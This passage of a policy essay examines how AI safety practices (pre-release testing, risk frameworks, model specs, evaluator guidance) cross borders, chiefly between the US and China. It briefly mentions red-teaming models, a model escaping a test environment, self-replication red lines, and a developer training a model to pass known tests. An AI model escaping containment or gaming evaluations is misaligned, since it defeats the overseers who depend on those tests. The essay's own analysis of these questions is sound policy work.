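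Critics also worry that large companies could write rules that they already meet but that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $5 million. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. The rule could keep the smaller company out of the market without making the larger one safer.

Companies have misused safety standards in this way before. In 1980 an American association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its widely used safety code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to the steel pipe makers' actions. Competition law makes AI companies nervous about sharing, but it also protects smaller firms from this kind of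 manipulation, which is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow.

The planned Authority could reduce the danger by giving smaller developers and independent experts a real vote, and by charging fees in proportion to revenue. It could also publish its standards for free, so that companies outside the body could learn from them. None of these measures would force a reluctant member to comply. Two of the three federal proposals would rely on independent organisations to check AI models, which might eventually give a private standards body legal backing. Congress would then have to decide whether the companies under inspection could also help run that body.

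## Whether safety practices cross national borders

If the standards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are drafting are adopted only in the United States, they will not cover Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, whose models people all over the world can download. Governments as well as commercial rivals could prevent a practice from spreading to those companies.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how standards of conduct spread among states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They identified three stages. First, committed advocates persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once enough have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point, and other governments follow, largely because they want to be respectable members of the international community. In the last stage, officials and professionals comply out of habit and nobody argues about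 the norm any more.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm rarely reached its tipping point before about a third of all states had adopted it. They thought it also mattered which states adopted it, because some are critical to the norm's purpose. In their example, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the agreement did not require any particular practice. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 does describe practices, but only nine governments have signed it, and neither the United States nor China is among them. Those nine are under 5% of the United Nations' 193 members, well short of a third, which would be 64 states. By this measure, testing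 dangerous models before release is still at the first stage among states.

The number of countries that sign an agreement also matters less for AI than it did for landmines. Every army that gave up mines made some ground safer, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so a hundred more signatures would change little without the two countries that have most of the developers.

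### Research ties between the United States and China

American and Chinese researchers have written more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. Stanford HAI (2022) counted 9,660 joint papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. American and British researchers, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560.

Growth had already slowed by then. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a later edition of Stanford's index, in which the number of joint papers rose only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest increase since 2010. The paper also links a fall in machine learning's share of international papers between 2020 and 2024 to weaker collaboration between the two countries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications. They place the peak of international collaboration in 2017–2021 and describe the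 years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation".

*The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields examined between 2018 and 2022, including ones with no military use. The share fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology and only 2.7 in engineering. If security policy were the main cause, engineering should have fallen further. Growth in China's domestic research fits this pattern better, because it can lower the share even while international collaboration increases. For example, if Chinese researchers write 250 of their 1,000 papers with foreign co-authors, and some years later 600 of 3,000, the share drops from 25% to 20% although the number of joint papers has more than doubled.

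That arithmetic can't explain why the number of researchers with both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, as Scientific American reported. In the Columbia students' map of safety research, people with several affiliations were often the brokers between groups.

Research still passes between the United States and China, but mostly to China. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese scientists cite American research far more than Americans cite Chinese research. Chinese researchers are therefore likely to read about an American safety method, while American researchers may miss a good Chinese one.

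Few studies count safety papers separately from other AI papers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. About 30% had an American author and 12% had a Chinese one. The count uses a very broad definition of safety. It leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it probably understates China's share. It also doesn't show how many articles had authors from both countries.

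Methods could spread between the United States and China through other countries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that between 2000 and 2021, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States in AI research and away from China, while Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Italy and Spain moved closer to both.

### What Chinese developers and institutes do

Chinese companies test their chatbots before release because the law requires it. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in early 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a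 set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered with the national regulator. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes China as more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws and requirements for public chatbots.

This looks like independent invention. The Chinese rules grew out of the state's control of online information, and many of the 31 risks concern forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the political system. Western testers of dangerous capabilities started from a fear of catastrophe. Yet Chinese and Western testers both check for needless refusals as well as harmful answers. The Chinese tests mainly cover a model's answers to the public, so a model could pass them and still be good at hacking. The rules also don't apply to models that a company develops in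 China but doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

Borrowing is more likely in the industry's voluntary promises. In December 2024, seven months after companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, China's AI Industry Alliance published its own set. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find flaws, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on frontier safety. Zhipu had also signed in Seoul, so at least one company knew both texts well. The Chinese signatories did not promise to publish a safety framework, or to hold back a model whose risks they could not keep below a stated limit.

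The closest Chinese equivalent of a Western framework came from two organisations outside the leading companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a "red line" should be suspended. This is the if-then design that Anthropic introduced in 2023, and the two organisations drew openly on the Seoul commitments and on international risk management standards. They added their own analysis of where a model is deployed, who might threaten or misuse it, and which of its abilities would make harm possible.

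The laboratory then used the framework to test recent models from several countries. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Much the same uncertainty led three American companies to add safeguards that year. The method has therefore crossed the border in practice as well as on paper, but the laboratory using it is a research institute. No Chinese developer is among the twelve companies with published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

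What leading open-weight developers publish about safety tests varies from one release to the next:

- DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published a detailed safety assessment that September, in a paper in *Nature*. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of an older OpenAI model, and better when DeepSeek's own filters were running. *Nature*'s news staff reported that the company added detail on safety in response to reviewers, so a journal drew out information that the launch had not.
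- Moonshot AI, in the technical report on its Kimi K2 model, described attacking the model with Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool from an American start-up. Software carried this practice across the border without any visible contact between researchers.
- Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, a set of free models that screen questions and answers in 119 languages and dialects. Developers elsewhere can use it, so tools can also travel out of China.

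These examples come from some of the most careful documents. SemiAnalysis found no matching safety results for the great majority of Chinese releases.

### Model specifications, from company document to international guidance

The spread of model specifications across borders is easier to trace than that of most safety practices. A model specification, or "model spec", describes how a developer wants its model to behave. It might cover whose instructions the model should follow when a user and the business running the service disagree.

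Anthropic showed in 2022 that it could train a model to follow a written list of principles, and in May 2023 it published the list it used for Claude. A year later OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which it describes as a guide for its own training and testing and a public reference point for critics. It later gave up its copyright in the text, so any company in the world may copy it.

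Researchers outside these companies then argued for wider use of model specs. In Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, the American researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the documents would help regulators, customers and other researchers see what a developer intended. European officials made the idea a requirement. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code must describe a model's principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse requests.

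In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a way to classify the contents of a spec, advises developers on writing and applying one, and lists eight open problems. Its 15 authors also include Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a government research institute that helps run the AI Industry Alliance), Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and researchers from Singapore and Cambridge.

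The route supports more than one view of how practices spread. Two companies set an example, a regulator made part of it compulsory, and a small group with personal ties in several countries adapted it for everyone. The Chinese authors could be especially useful because their institutes already advise Chinese companies.

Developers can copy the form of a foreign spec more easily than its content. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which would determine some of the content of a Chinese spec, and an American company could not simply adopt that content. Writing a spec is also much easier than making a model obey it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan recommends that developers explain how they check a model against its spec and report how well it complies. Without such reports, a well-written spec shows only that a developer has adopted the practice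 on paper.

### What each international channel carries

Seven channels now bring governments, companies or scientists from several countries together on AI safety. They differ in who takes part and what they pass on.

| Channel | American participants | Chinese participants | What it mainly moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists | Scientists | Words |
| Singapore Consensus | Scientists and companies | Scientists and companies | Priorities, and some methods since 2026 |
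| International AI Safety Report | Scientists and companies | Scientists and a government nominee | Evidence |
| Network of government AI institutes | Government institute | None | Methods |
| Paris Declaration | Companies | None | Words, with a plan to share methods |
| Britain's plan for the G20 | Government | Government | Nothing yet |
| US–China dialogue | Government | Government | Warnings, if the channel opens |

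Senior scientists have met since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), organised by the Safe AI Forum. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Their statement contained no tests, but 16 months later the Shanghai framework also used the term "red lines" and tested for several of the same dangers, so the scientists' wording may have helped shape a method. Western companies had published similar thresholds by then, so the statement's influence is hard to isolate.

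The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, was a list of research priorities. The second, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. No contributor listed DeepSeek or Z.ai as an employer. The second edition's companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, gives ten principles and examples of how companies apply them. One principle is to give an agent no more access than its task requires, which engineers in China could apply as readily as those in the United States. But the contributors wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

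The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a common account of the evidence but deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated an adviser. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included American companies but no Chinese ones, although two Tsinghua University professors served as senior advisers. Chinese developers therefore had less chance to correct what the report says about Chinese practice.

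The government institutes exchange methods most directly. Their group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

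At San Diego the members agreed on eight points about good testing, which are listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, testers should decide what a test is for before they build it, and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. In July 2026 the members finished their first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), gives advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities and finding errors in a test. This advice is close to the practical knowledge that a newcomer would otherwise need a colleague to explain.

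China is not a member of the network, so its institutions miss the workshops where members compare failed tests, although anyone there can read the guidance. China's counterpart to the members' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the coalition pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI. The American institute also treats the network partly as a place to compete. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said that it would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

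The Paris Declaration followed a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests in a standard format and to create a public store of them, which could include test protocols and benchmarking tools. The developers also committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, even during training.

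A working store of test protocols would make methods available in any country with an internet connection. So far it has only been promised, and the developers need to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Paris Call was too weak, that it set no shared limits on risk, and that Google and Meta had not signed.

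Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November. Unlike the Paris signatories, the G20 includes both critical states, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the text.

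### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

The governments tried again in 2026. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on "best practices" for keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, Brookings (2026) reported. In September the presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

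That last item would make a safety practice part of relations between the two states, but China's public summary did not mention it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Beijing calls the talks a dialogue on AI, while Washington calls them a dialogue on "super intelligence". Neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Without an agreed threshold, one government might report a minor escape from a test environment while the other failed to report a serious one.

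### What stops a practice at the border

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, not the sharing of safety tests. They still hinder cooperation on safety, because Beijing can ask for looser controls in return. Some people have suggested easing the controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any such deal, which would be risky because a government can check a delivery of chips far more easily than it can check how carefully a company tests its models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that in September the controls were not part of the American proposal for incident alerts. Keeping the subjects separate lets small agreements go ahead, but it also gives Beijing less reason to make large ones.

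Visa and research-security rules affect the spread of skill more directly. Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, which subjected joint research to national-security scrutiny. The Biden administration ended it in 2022, but ArcaMax, a news syndicator, reports that Congress has been considering whether to revive it and ban much joint research. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had also advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Researchers who can't travel can still read a test protocol, but they lose the chance to learn it in person from someone who has run it, as the Wuhan laboratory staff did during their training in Lyon.

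The US and China distrust each other's safety proposals. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe American accusations of AI theft as one obstacle. The Chinese state media outlet People's Daily reports in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) that the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems days before an international internet conference in Wuzhen in November. The order may have good security reasons, but it removes a customer that could have asked DeepSeek for better test results.

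Even willing officials may struggle to organise an exchange. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that administrative capacity could be a more immediate limit than mistrust, because many agencies with overlapping duties have a say in AI.

Language differences cause subtler problems. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese promise of *anquan* testing may refer to censorship, data protection, hacking or loss of control. Two companies can therefore make similar promises but plan different work. In 2025, members of the institute network tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A country that adopts an English test without adapting it could therefore get a reassuring result about a model that is less safe for its own people.

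States without a frontier developer have no company to regulate at home and little power to demand access to a model before its release. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, but its market is too small for a threat of exclusion to worry OpenAI. Such countries can still test models in local languages, require test results from their governments' suppliers, or act together, as the EU's members do. Singapore has no developer in the Future of Life Institute's index, but it has become one of the most useful intermediaries because both American and Chinese companies are willing to send people there.

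### Whether sharing safety methods gives away capability

The most serious objection to this kind of cooperation is that many safety methods also make models more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also turned erratic text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people use. An American company that taught a Chinese rival such a method in 2021 would have given away a commercial and perhaps a military advantage.

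Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They asked whether joint work in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They judged that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems might be suitable for cooperation. The table applies similar questions to five things testers could share. The ratings are rough judgements for illustration.

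| What testers could share | What a rival could gain besides safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A template for reporting results | Almost nothing | Very low |
| A protocol for designing, scoring and checking a test | A little help in measuring its own progress | Low |
| Techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities | Better performance from its own models | Medium |
| Training methods that make a model more obedient | A more useful product or weapon | High |
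| Prompts that extract weapons instructions | The instructions themselves | Very high |

Testing protocols are near the top of the table, which supports the reply that rivals can share some methods without losing much. Sharing them still carries some risk, because a developer that knows exactly how others will test its model can train the model to pass. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute has suggested a compromise in which evaluators in general explain a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous data and details of successful attacks.

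Keeping methods secret also has a drawback. Americans can use Chinese open-weight models, so they benefit directly if the developers test those models well. Former US officials told the South China Morning Post that talks with China give Washington insight into the country's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing presumably expects to learn about the US in the same way.

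The objection is strongest for skills that a written protocol leaves out. A Chinese team that copied the institute network's guidance might still lack them, and experienced testers could teach those skills by working with the team for a few weeks. This would also teach the team to get more out of its own models, so a government that is willing to publish the protocol may refuse to send the testers.
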